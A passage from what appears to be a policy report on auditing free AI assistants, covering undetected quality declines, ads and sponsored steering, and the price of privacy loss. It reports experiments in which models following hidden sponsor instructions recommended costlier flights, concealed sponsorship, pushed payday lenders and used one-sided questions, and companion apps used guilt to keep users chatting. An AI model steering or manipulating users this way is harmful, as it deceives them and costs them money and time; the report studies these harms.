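On 4 March, Anthropic reduced how much Claude reasoned by default before answering, because long waits had made the program seem frozen. It told users about this change and reversed it on 7 April after they complained. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that made Claude repeatedly lose its earlier reasoning in any session left idle for more than an hour. On 16 April, it added a hidden instruction to keep answers short, which made Claude worse at coding.

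Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Its internal tests did not reproduce the problems. Fortune (2026) was reporting users' anger by 14 April, nine days before the company published its explanation. Anthropic said that specific, repeatable examples from users helped it find the causes.

Most of the audits in this field would have missed all three faults. The API was unaffected, so tests like Scherr's would have found nothing. The memory bug appeared only in sessions that someone had left and resumed, so the broadcasters would have missed it because they put each question in a new chat. The short-answer instruction passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one test, about the size of the fall in the sample-size example. Anthropic withdrew the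 instruction after four days. To detect the drop in that time, an outsider would have needed to run hundreds or thousands of coding tasks, and to have already run the same tasks before the change.

In the summer of 2025, a routing error and two other faults worsened Claude's answers. In its worst hour, on 31 August, the routing error affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). A monthly audit would almost certainly have missed that hour. Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand or time of day, but outsiders had no way to check.

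Users noticed the 2026 faults partly because programmers find out quickly when code doesn't work. Someone who asks a free assistant about her pension may not discover a mistake for years. General ratings would not help much either. Awan and colleagues found that users were about equally satisfied with Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, even though those models score very differently on standard tests. Complaints are therefore a good reason to start an audit, especially if many people report the same fault, but a lack of complaints is poor evidence that quality has held up.

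### What would settle a dispute

A provider could help most by keeping each old free version available to auditors for several months, including its settings and hidden instructions. Auditors could then put new questions to the old and new versions on the same day and have people grade the answers blind. The questions could not have leaked into training data and would be equally hard for both versions. About 780 questions might be enough to detect a three-point fall.

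Auditors would still need to know what free users receive. A provider could show which model wrote each answer and publish a dated record of changes to models, reasoning settings and message limits. These disclosures would have shown when free users stopped getting GPT-4o. They would also show whether someone who got worse answers in the afternoon had been given a worse model or had used up her allowance. Providers may object that publishing hidden instructions would help rivals and people trying to get around safeguards, but they could give the instructions to a regulator in confidence.

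Auditors could test the free version for declines in quality without relying on the provider. If a few hundred volunteers each sent several test questions a day from their own free accounts, the provider would find it hard to pick out the test questions, and the results would cover many accounts and times of day. Volunteers would have to use some of their free messages on the test, and auditors would have to keep the assistant's memory of past chats from affecting the answers.

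In a dispute about a past decline, however, the provider may be the only one with evidence, such as results from its own tests on users. If it ran no such tests and has deleted the old version, an authority may never establish whether the free assistant got worse.

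## Can commercial steering of answers be detected and valued?

An accurate answer can still favor a seller over the user. If an assistant recommends a good $900 mattress when an equally good one costs $600, a test that only checks facts won't detect the problem. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), instructing models to serve ads while answering lowered their scores on certain standard tests by only about 2%.

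Advertising can affect an assistant's users in three ways. A company can show labelled ads beside an answer, let sponsorship change the answer, or design the assistant to keep people talking. ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overviews already show labelled ads. Researchers have found that some companion apps, which offer friendship or romance, use manipulation to prolong conversations. But the evidence that sponsorship changes answers comes almost entirely from experiments in which researchers told a model to favour a seller.

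Some products already make ads harder to tell apart from answers. Qiu and Mei report that Copilot introduces its ads with an "ad voice" that explains how the ads relate to the conversation. *Ads for Agents* (2026) measures a newer practice, in which outside tools put ads into the results that a model reads before writing its answer.

### Who sees the labelled ads

Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published the first detailed audit of ChatGPT's ads, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, in August 2026. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they created 91 simulated accounts to represent people of different incomes and racial groups. They collected 3,602 ads in more than 127,000 conversations, or about three per 100. The ads were clearly separate from the answers and generally promoted a company rather than a particular product.

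Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to see ads. Each extra $1,000 of household income multiplied the odds of seeing one by 0.98, so for an account that was $50,000 richer the odds were about a third as high:

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

Small differences add up over 50 steps, so rounding alone could put the result anywhere from 0.28 to 0.47. The audit cannot show what caused the pattern. Advertisers may have targeted poorer areas, or the conversations the researchers generated for poorer accounts may have covered subjects with more ads. If the pattern holds for real users, poorer people give up more of their attention for the same free plan, and an average across all users would hide this.

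About six weeks after the ads began, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and low rates of users dismissing ads, but gave no figures. The report is in a 26 March update to *በChatGPT ውስጥ ማስታወቂያዎችን መሞከር* (2026), the Amharic edition of the company's announcement.

These measures would miss much of the harm that ads can do. Users dismiss an ad only if they notice it and think dismissing it is worth a click, so a low dismissal rate could mean that they like the ads, ignore them or have got used to them. The rate also leaves out anyone who has turned ads off, upgraded or moved to Claude. Trust depends on what users know. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment in which users trusted the AI less when a product they had asked for was labelled as advertised. An assistant that hid the payment might have kept their trust, so judging ads by trust alone would give a company a reason to hide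 them. OpenAI would also need to report changes in use, since Facebook's ads reduced the time people spent there without measurably changing the value they put on it.

SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* is a weaker source, because the company sells software for making websites more visible in search. It found ads on 29% of healthcare prompts. During its ad test, OpenAI promised to keep ads away from sensitive topics, including health. OpenAI may have changed that rule since, and a healthcare prompt can be a harmless question about toothbrushes, but a regulator who judges conduct would want to see those prompts.

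In 96% of ad placements, the answer did not cite the advertiser as a source. This suggests that buying an ad rarely gets a company cited. To confirm this, researchers would need to know how often ChatGPT cites the same companies when they are not advertising.

### Models that favour a seller

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. Hidden instructions encouraged but did not require the models to favour certain airlines, chosen at random for each trial. Each model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at about half the price. Eighteen models recommended the more expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

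The models recommended the sponsored flight more often to people who seemed well off (64%) than to people who seemed poor (49%). This is the reverse of the pattern in the audit of labelled ads, so the two kinds of advertising could harm different people.

In another experiment, users asked to book a particular flight, and the models often brought up a sponsored alternative. When they did, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, so a regulator who checked only for false claims would have missed the undisclosed sponsorship.

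In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments with ten open models and two older OpenAI models. A short request from the user cut the open models' rate of sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0%, and the OpenAI models' rate from 53% to zero. The request told the assistant to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table worked almost as well on the open models, cutting the rate to 2.4%.

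This defence works when the user knows exactly what she wants. It would help less with a mattress, because the cheapest acceptable one may not be the best value and the assistant decides which ones to list. It also doesn't help people who don't think to ask. When hidden instructions told the assistant to promote payday lenders and users described financial trouble, the two OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials.

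The replication also shows how much the result can depend on the grader. Three AI graders read the same 1,000 replies about flights and found sponsored recommendations in 47%, 65% and 71% of them. A regulator who switched graders between two measurements could report a large rise in steering even if the assistant's behavior had not changed.

An ad may influence a model just by being in the text the model reads. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled drug ad raised the share of responses that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. An ad that looks separate from the answer on the user's screen could therefore affect later answers if the model can read it.

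### What people notice

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied how steering affects people by having 2,012 American e-book readers each choose a book to receive. The researchers secretly and randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. In the table, detection accuracy is the share of the books a person named as promoted that actually were. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.

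| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The labels made a small difference that could be due to chance. Labels may therefore do little to protect people from a sales pitch inside an answer, even if they work for a separate ad. An auditor who looked only for praise of the sponsored books would miss much of the steering, because people were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot described the other books flatly or added caveats to them.

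An assistant can also steer people through the questions it asks before it recommends anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) describes a simulation with two pairs of headphones that have the same battery life. The sponsored pair is more comfortable, but the other is much better in another respect. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares most about the other pair's strength truthfully answers "comfort" and gets the sponsored pair. A shopper who cares most about comfort has an identical conversation and gets the same pair, so nobody could tell from the transcripts which shopper had lost out.

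A model told to ask such one-sided questions raised the share of sponsored choices from 40% to 70% in 40 test cases. When Li told the model only that the platform would benefit from a sale and that the model should remain helpful, the share did not change. No real shoppers took part, so the simulation shows that this kind of steering is possible but not that it is common.

### Putting a price on a steered choice

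To value the harm, researchers can compare what the user bought with what she would have bought otherwise:

loss = (price paid − price of the alternative) + (value of the alternative − value of the product bought)

The difference in value, called the loss of fit, is how much less the product suits her. If the two products are equally good, only the price difference matters. If she pays $40 instead of $30 for shoes she values $6 more, she loses $4.

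In the replication of the flight experiment, the sponsored flights cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the alternatives $500 to $700, on comparable schedules. Using the middle of each range, a passenger who took the sponsored flight would lose $750. If the assistant recommended it half the time, as GPT-5.1 did, and one user in five followed the advice (an invented figure), the average loss would be

0.5 × 0.2 × $750 = $75 per request

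With a 10% commission, one of the rates Wu and colleagues tested, the booking site would earn $135 from a sale that cost the passenger an extra $750. Steering can therefore cost users several times what the provider earns from it. If sponsorship ever changed ChatGPT's answers, the $2 or $3 a year that its ads bring in per non-paying user would be a poor guide to the harm.

In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal gave 265 people €15 each to make a real clothing purchase on Amazon and let them keep the change. Some used ordinary search, and others had help from ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products. People with an assistant spent more, and the version instructed to steer them raised spending by more than €1 on average. Zac and Gal found no meaningful difference in the products' Amazon ratings, so if ratings measure quality, people paid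 more without getting better products.

Ratings are only a rough measure, since a buyer may prefer a brand for its cut, and part of the extra euro would then pay for something the buyer values. The results for the ordinary assistants are the most useful to a regulator, because nobody had told them to raise spending. They tended to suggest established brands, while Amazon's search favoured best sellers. People can therefore overpay even without sponsorship. Researchers should compare a sponsored assistant with an unsponsored one, not with a search engine, to isolate the harm from sponsorship.

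Loss of fit is harder to price. Salvi and colleagues offered each participant $1 in place of the chosen book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups, so persuasion didn't noticeably lower the value people put on their choice. But the test was not very sensitive. In a pilot, almost everyone took $2 over the book. If about 35% of people valued their book at between $1 and $2, spread evenly across that range, a loss of 10 cents would change the decisions of only 3 or 4 people in 100. With about 400 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 9 percentage points, equivalent to a loss of 27 cents.

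The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were as good on average as the others, which also made a loss less likely. Real advertisers may pay most to promote products that would not sell as well on their merits.

The researchers then told participants which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion, but by only 1 percentage point in the search group. Some people may have changed their minds about the book, and others may simply have resented the manipulation.

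### When a user says goodbye

A provider that earns money from ads or subscriptions may also gain by keeping people in a conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, an AI model simulated a user who said goodbye after four exchanges. Five of the apps replied with guilt, pleading, teasing hints or other pressure to stay in an average of 37% of cases, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, used none of these tactics.

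De Freitas and colleagues then had 1,161 American adults talk to an AI companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed 16 more seconds on average. When the companion replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they left, they stayed 98 seconds. They stayed out of curiosity, and the researchers found no sign that they stayed out of enjoyment. If an hour of a user's time is worth $20, the extra 82 seconds cost her about 46 cents, less whatever she gained by satisfying her curiosity.

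These results carry over only partly to ChatGPT or Gemini. The researchers chose companion apps because those apps sell an emotional relationship, and they deliberately excluded general assistants. Someone who asks a general assistant for a recipe has little reason to say goodbye after getting it. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in only about 12% to 23% of the conversations they examined, even though these were with companions and other social chatbots.

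The closest equivalent in a general assistant is a question or offer at the end of an answer. It can exploit the same curiosity, but it may also be what the user needs next. A provider that tests answers with and without such offers should therefore measure completed tasks as well as time spent chatting.

In a further experiment, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to leave the app, especially if the companion sounded needy or coercive. But the hint about one more thing kept people longest, and only 4% of those who replied to it reacted negatively. The fear of losing users is therefore least likely to deter companies from using the most effective tactic.

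### What the ad-free option reveals

ChatGPT's free users can choose between ads and fewer messages, but their choice is only a rough guide to how much the ads harm them. Let a be the monthly harm of the ads to a user and m the value of the messages and tools she would lose by turning them off. If she understands the choice, keeping the ads implies that a is less than m, and turning them off implies that a is greater than m. Neither choice gives a figure for a. A user who hates the ads may still keep them because she needs the messages more.

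Go subscribers could avoid ads by moving up to Plus for another $12 a month. If they know this and stay on Go, the ads do them less than $12 of harm a month, or $144 a year. This upper limit rules out very little, because it is about 50 to 70 times what the ads bring in per non-paying user.

People may also keep ads because they are on by default or because they don't know they can turn them off. The setting that turns them off is called "Reduce message limits", which describes what the user gives up rather than what she gains. Lower limits would barely affect people who send only two or three messages a day, unless they use tools such as image generation. If most of these people keep the ads, they either don't mind them or haven't found the setting. OpenAI could find out which by asking a random group of users to choose, with neither option selected in advance.

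The number of users who keep ads also depends on what they lose by turning them off. When OpenAI reportedly lifted the cap on free text chats in August 2026, users who turned off ads had more to lose. If more people kept ads after that, it would not show that they minded ads less.

Researchers could estimate the cost of ads to users by letting them give up messages to turn the ads off, and randomly varying how many they must give up. For example, with invented numbers, if half of users turn off the ads when they must give up 60 messages a month, and a separate experiment shows that they value each message at 3 cents, the median cost of the ads is about $1.80 a month. The method works only for ads that users can see, because people cannot choose to avoid steering they don't know about.

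### How a limit on ads can help or hurt

In the model by Ji and colleagues, consumers can do best with a moderate limit on ads, partly because a complete ban can make some users unprofitable to serve. The model also shows which users would become unprofitable under a ban.

Users differ in how much they value quality, on a scale θ from 0 to 1. When the provider improves a cheap plan, some subscribers to better plans are tempted to switch to it, so the provider has to charge them less to keep them. It therefore treats each user as worth less than her own valuation:

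virtual value = θ − (1 − F(θ)) / f(θ)

Here F(θ) is the share of users who value quality less than she does, and f(θ) is how densely users cluster around her valuation. If valuations are evenly spread, the virtual value is 2θ − 1, which is negative for the lower half of users. A provider relying only on subscriptions would offer these users no useful service, even though they would benefit from it. Advertising can make it profitable to serve some of them. A very tight limit can remove most of the advertising revenue and so have much the same effect as a ban.

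With no limit on ads in the middle plans, the provider can charge more for the best plan, even though its ad-free service is unchanged. A survey of people who see ads would miss this harm because the subscribers who pay the higher price never see them.

Ji and colleagues assume that ads make the service less useful but do not estimate by how much, so their model cannot show whether ChatGPT has too many ads. It does suggest that ad revenue is a poor measure of harm, because if computing becomes much cheaper, a provider may improve its service, show fewer ads and still earn more from them. Harm per user could therefore have risen or fallen as ChatGPT's ad revenue grew during 2026.

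### A test of live answers

Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the difference that a commercial intervention makes for the same user and question:

influence = P(product recommended with the intervention) − P(product recommended without it)

Nobody appears to have published a test for commercial steering in the live answers from ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini. Comparing free ChatGPT accounts with ads on to those with ads off would be a start. But if sponsorship changed the answers for everyone, the comparison would not detect it, because both groups would receive the same altered answers.

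Researchers could instead recruit 50 small companies with comparable products and buy ChatGPT ads for a randomly chosen group of them each week. They would then ask the same shopping questions from many accounts and count how often the answers recommend each company, ignoring the ads themselves. If companies appear more often in the weeks when they advertise, the payments are changing the answers.

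Testing whether a company's ads make it appear more often in an assistant's recommendations would take thousands of answers. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) audits ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews with 117 shopping queries, each repeated three times, and finds that the recommendations varied substantially between repetitions. To detect a rise from 20% to 25% in how often a company appears, researchers would need about 1,100 answers with its ads running and 1,100 without. Detecting a rise from 20% to 22% would take about 6,500 of each.

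If the test found no effect, that would be evidence against the simplest form of steering, in which advertisers pay for better treatment in the answers. A provider could still favour its own shopping service or its business partners, and sellers could still rewrite their websites to influence the assistant's answers. To check for favouritism by the provider, a regulator could demand the assistant's hidden instructions and have the provider run the same questions through the assistant with its advertising and shopping systems disconnected.

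If the answers differed, researchers could randomly assign real shoppers to each version and record what they bought and what they paid. They could then value the loss of fit by asking each shopper how much she would have to be paid to swap her purchase for the product the other version recommended.

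## Can the loss of privacy be given a price?

A shopper who follows sponsored advice can compare what she paid with what she might have paid. If an assistant passes her questions to another company, she gets no record of the transfer and will probably never find out about it. Researchers can trace some of this data from outside, but their estimates of what the loss of privacy costs her vary widely.

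### Where the conversations go

For *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) opened accounts on 20 popular chatbot websites and typed "pregnancy test near me" into each one. They recorded everything the browser sent while the page loaded and the chatbot answered. They decoded this traffic and searched it for the question, the address or identifier of the conversation, and the account holder's name and email. They also searched for hashed emails, scrambled versions that companies use to recognise the same person on different websites. They checked who owned each domain that received data, so data that Gemini sent to Google Analytics did not count as going to a third party.

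Seventeen of the 20 chatbots sent information to at least one other company. Three of them (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent readable text from questions and answers to Microsoft Clarity, a service that lets website owners replay what visitors did. Fifteen shared conversation addresses or identifiers with advertising, analytics or social media companies. Jazlan and colleagues seem to count Gemini among the 15, but they report that it contacted only Google's own domains, so the number that shared this data with another company may be 14.

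An identifier lets the recipient connect several events to one conversation, but doesn't by itself reveal what anyone asked. If anyone with the conversation's address can open it, the recipient could also read the text. Seven of the chatbots offered a private mode, and none of them sent content or identity to a third party in that mode.

The test used one question per session in Chrome, which did not block trackers, and it left out phone apps. It also could not trace data once the provider had received it. ChatGPT and Copilot sent some analytics data through their own web addresses, after which outsiders could not follow it. Meta AI contacted no third parties, but users cannot opt out of having Meta use these chats to target ads on its other apps, according to PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots*. A regulator who counted only third parties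 would rate Meta AI among the most private assistants.

Outsiders mostly have to rely on the terms of service to learn what happens inside the companies. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) found that six leading developers all trained their models on users' chats by default, and that some offered no way to refuse. Christakis (2026) compared five providers in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* and found that all reserve the right to have people read conversations. Reviewed chats can remain on file for up to three years after the user deletes them. At least two providers treat a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down as permission to use the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Pogorelec reported that OpenAI says it will ask users before personalising their ads.

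People also tell chatbots more than they tell search engines. IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* gives the example of someone who might search for "headache nausea" but will tell an assistant how long she has felt ill and what she fears it is. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, a 2025 survey of 300 American ChatGPT users, found that 82% called their conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, but nearly half had discussed their health and over a third their finances.

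Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, interviewed 18 women who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. The women thought chatbots put their privacy at greater risk than search engines did. Most accepted the risk because the answers were useful, but they were more wary of asking about abortion.

### Four ways to estimate a price

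Researchers can ask how much people would pay to protect their data (WTP) or accept to disclose it (WTA), look at what buyers pay for data, or estimate the expected cost of a leak.

The most relevant willingness-to-pay figures come from *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026). Zou, who works at the technology company Profound, had 1,999 American users choose between hypothetical assistants that differed in monthly price and in how they handled conversations. A guarantee that no human would review chats made people 11.6 percentage points more likely to choose a plan. Each extra dollar of monthly price made them about one point less likely to choose it, so the guarantee was worth an estimated $11.20 a month. A guarantee that chats would not be used for training was worth $2.97. For highly sensitive tasks, the two values rose to $15.24 and $4.35.

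Nobody in this experiment paid anything, and the estimates leave out the choices in which people rejected both plans. Actual behaviour suggests much lower values. Only 18% of Zou's respondents had ever paid for a plan with better privacy, and many people don't use the free opt-outs from training that most developers provide. But about 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on their chats, so their failure to opt out is weak evidence of what they would pay.

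Willingness to accept (WTA) is the smallest payment a user would take to give up privacy protection she already has, whereas willingness to pay (WTP) is the most she would pay to get it. The appropriate measure depends on who has the right to the chats to begin with. If they belong to the user until she agrees to share them, her loss is her WTA. If the provider may use them unless she pays, her loss is her WTP.

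Market prices would make surveys unnecessary, but users rarely sell their data directly. The nearest evidence comes from *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (Alizadeh and Gilardi, 2025), a study that offered people real money for their data from X, formerly Twitter. About 67% were willing to sell. Posts on X are often public already, so the same people might ask much more for a year of ChatGPT conversations.

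The expected cost of a leak is its probability multiplied by the loss it would cause:

expected cost = chance of a leak × loss if it happens

In a hypothetical case, a user with a 1% chance each year of a leak that would cost them $500 has an expected loss of $5 a year. Individual losses could differ widely from this average, because a leaked recipe costs the user nothing, while a leaked question about abortion could lead to prosecution in some American states.

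People also respond to more than the expected cost. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) had 610 people choose between a standard option and one personalised by AI that might leak their data. A known 30% risk of a leak did not reduce the number who chose personalisation, but an unknown risk between 10% and 50% did. If every value in that range is equally likely, the average risk is also 30%, so the formula would give the same cost in both cases. Users of real assistants also face an unknown risk.

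### Why the experiments disagree

The gap between willingness to accept (WTA) and willingness to pay (WTP) is unusually large for privacy. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein tested this in *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013) by giving shoppers at a mall near Pittsburgh either a $10 gift card that left purchases untracked or a $12 card that allowed tracking (described in Kaspersky's *$2 Privacy and Bad Bargains*). About half of those who started with the untracked card kept it rather than trade their privacy for an extra $2. Among those who started with the tracked card, the share willing to give up $2 for privacy was only about a fifth as large.

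The data, the money and the kind of people were the same, so the difference came from the starting point. Most assistants train on chats by default. Users who feel they have already lost their privacy may therefore put a low value on it, and a company could then cite that value to justify the default.

*The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2017) found that small rewards can outweigh people's stated privacy concerns. When a student club at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave undergraduates $100 in Bitcoin, it asked them for their friends' email addresses. About 5% entered only invalid addresses to protect their friends. When the club offered a free pizza in return, the share fell to 2.5%, and students who said they cared about privacy responded much like the rest.

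The pizza changed the behaviour of only a few students in every hundred, since about 95% gave at least one real address without it. The students were also giving away their friends' privacy, so the result is weak evidence of what they would charge for their own. Athey and colleagues acknowledge that their findings support two opposite conclusions. Either small temptations lead people to act against their real preferences, so they need protection, or people exaggerate their concern in surveys because doing so has no consequences for them.

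An experiment by Svirsky (2025) supports the first reading. When people could see the trade-off, many gave up nearly an hour's wages to keep their Facebook profile private. When they had to click a button to learn which of two options would expose their profile, 56% didn't click, and only 40% kept it private. The others gave it up for at most 50 cents. Zou's survey showed the privacy terms next to the price, whereas a real assistant leaves them in separate documents, so her method should give higher values than people's behaviour does.

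Better information may not close this gap. Zou found that users who knew their assistant's training policy used more privacy tools, but this may be because careful people do both. In the MIT experiment, which assigned information at random, reassuring text about encryption made students less likely to protect themselves. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of that study, concludes that explaining the trade-offs does not stop people from acting against their stated preferences.

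Studies may also be measuring different things. *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy* separates people's dislike of being known from their concern about the economic consequences. For example, a healthy woman who could get cheaper insurance by revealing her chats about marathon training might still refuse because she doesn't want an insurer reading them. An experiment in which only researchers receive the data mostly measures her dislike of being known, while a calculation based on insurance premiums measures only the economic consequences and would count the disclosure as a gain.

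People's willingness to share data also depends on who receives it and how it will be used. *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* found that people shared less when the recipient could profit by trading their data. The ChatGPT users surveyed in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* were willing to let a chatbot use their chat history to personalise its answers, but not to have that history used to improve their social media feeds. A chat history therefore has no single price, even for one person. The same users refused to give the chatbot their search history or emails, even for premium features worth $200.

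### What one person's data reveals about others

Someone who values her privacy highly may still sell it for very little if other people's data has already given most of it away. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, show this with a model of a platform that buys data in order to predict its users. In the two-person version, once the other person has shared her data, the lowest payment a user will accept is

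lowest price = v × (1 − ρ²)

Here v is the value of her privacy and ρ is the correlation between the two people. The higher the correlation, the less privacy she can still protect by refusing.

In an example with invented numbers, knowing everything about either of two sisters is worth $10 to the platform. The younger sister values her privacy at $5 and the older at $30. The correlation between their data is 0.95, so each sister's data reveals about 90% of what the platform wants to know about the other.

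The younger sister would sell her data for $5, and the platform would pay that. The older sister then loses $27 of privacy without compensation. By refusing to sell, she could protect only the remaining $3, so she accepts $3. But if the older sister sells, the younger sister has only 50 cents of privacy left to protect, so the platform can offer her 50 cents instead of $5. The platform pays $3.50 in total for privacy worth $35.

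VoxEU's *Can we have too much data?* explains a model in which two sisters' data is together worth $20 to a platform, but once the platform has one sister's data, the other's adds only $1. One person's data can therefore be nearly worthless even though everyone's together is valuable. An economist who relied on the prices paid would record a tenth of the sisters' loss. The article makes this objection to studies that infer from low payments that people don't care about privacy.

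Sharing can do more good than harm even when the price is low. If the older sister valued her privacy at $8, the correlation would still lower the sisters' payment, but the platform would gain $20 while they lost $13 of privacy. With her privacy valued at $30, they lose $15 more than the platform gains. Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms does not solve the problem and may make it worse. A regulator could therefore miss this harm by comparing an assistant with what stronger rivals would offer.

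The model probably fits shopping habits better than secrets. A sister's chats may predict which mattress a woman will buy, but not whether she has had an abortion, unless the sister asked the assistant about it. For secrets, a user can still protect a lot by refusing to share her data, so her asking price should be closer to her true loss.

Other people's data can also help a user. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (Sun, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that can charge $3, which only keen customers will pay, or $1, which everyone will pay. It charges $3 if it believes that more than a third of customers are keen, because selling to a third at $3 earns as much as selling to all at $1. When a retailer shares data about one shopper, the insurer may change its estimate for everyone who resembles her. Some of them will then pay $3 instead of $1, and others will get a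 discount, although none of them dealt with the retailer.

In Sun's model, the best rule lets each customer decide whether a seller may use the shared data to set that customer's price. It does better than a ban or no rule because customers who would get a discount can agree and the rest can refuse. But customers would have to know whether the data would raise or lower their price, and Svirsky's participants often didn't click a button even to learn something much simpler.

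### The objection to any price

On a rights-based view, these estimates measure the wrong thing. A stranger who reads a woman's diary without her consent wrongs her even if she never finds out, and even if she would have sold it to him for $50. Pricing the intrusion counts only the payment she missed, not the lack of consent. It also makes the same intrusion count as less serious when the victim is poor, because someone who needs money will accept less.

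Acquisti and colleagues quote marketing professor Shane Frederick's suggestion that people who demand a high price for their data may be signalling that their dignity is not for sale. If he is right, some of the highest answers in a willingness-to-accept survey are refusals to sell, and an economist who averages them in or discards them as outliers misreads them.

Economists can reply that courts need a figure before they can compensate anyone, and that people do trade privacy for other things, as the women who asked chatbots about their health did. Even a rough price can show a regulator what matters most to users. Zou's respondents valued keeping their data from human reviewers almost four times as much as keeping it out of training, although she notes that public debate concentrates on training.

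Supporters of the rights-based view can answer that a ranking doesn't require dollar values, and that a woman who tells an assistant about her pregnancy has not agreed to tell an advertiser. Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* raised this concern in 2024, before ChatGPT had ads. The German Facebook case also shows that a court can protect people's data without pricing it.

The rights-based argument is stronger for deciding whether a company may use the data at all, since a low price may only reflect a poorly chosen default setting or a relative's disclosure of the same information. Where the law allows a practice, knowing how much users value each protection helps a regulator choose between, for example, shorter storage and a limit on human review.

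### Measuring privacy without a price

Regulators can track several signs of lost privacy without converting them into money. They could repeat the test by Jazlan and colleagues every month, with more questions and with phone apps, and count how many companies receive conversation text, identifiers or emails. They could also compare how long providers keep chats. Christakis found one provider that stores them for 30 days if the user refuses to let them be used for training, and for five years if the user agrees. To check that companies follow their own terms, regulators would have to inspect the companies' systems.

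Researchers can also test whether users understand a provider's terms by asking them whether other people may read their chats, whether the provider trains on the chats, and how long it keeps them. If the share of correct answers fell after a provider changed its terms, fewer users would be giving informed consent, whatever price they put on their data.

For mergers, Waehrer (2022), in *Is Loss of Privacy the Price that Consumers Pay*, proposes a measure based on where users go when they leave over privacy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ChatGPT and Gemini merged, and that 40% of the users who left ChatGPT for this reason would switch to Gemini, where each earns a profit of $1.50 a month. Every departure would then cost the merged firm 60 cents less than it cost ChatGPT alone. If serving a ChatGPT user costs $2 a month, that cost would have to fall by 30% to cancel the added incentive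 to weaken privacy:

0.40 × $1.50 / $2 = 30%

The method needs no value for privacy, but it works only if free users are profitable and notice when their privacy gets worse.

No published study appears to have paid people real money for their chat histories. A provider could run one by randomly giving half of a sample of free users a month in which no human may review their chats, then offering them varying sums to give up this protection. It would give the other half cash and let them buy the same protection at varying prices. Within each half, some people would see the terms beside the offer and others would have to click to read them. With about 400 people in each group, researchers could reliably detect a difference of 10 percentage points in the share who choose protection at a given price.

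The researchers could test the effect of other people's data by recruiting pairs of friends and telling some participants that their friend had already agreed to share. If those participants asked for much less money than the others, market prices would understate the loss. If sellers still demanded several times what buyers would pay, even when the terms were clearly displayed, a regulator would have to decide who owns the chats before choosing a figure.

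## Can the harms be added into one figure?

Even if economists agreed on a price for privacy, they could not add it to the costs of ads, flattery and steering and subtract the sum from the $172 billion a year that AI tools may be worth to Americans. The $172 billion figure compares having today's assistants with having none, while most estimates of harm compare today's assistants with other versions, such as one without ads or one that flatters less.

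### One user and five comparisons

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a free assistant is worth $40 a month to a user before counting its ads, which reduce that value by $3 to $37. Last year's version gave slightly worse answers but had no ads, and was worth $38. The paid version is worth $52 and costs $20. Under stronger competition, the provider would offer her answers worth $41 and halve the harm from the ads, leaving her with $39.50.

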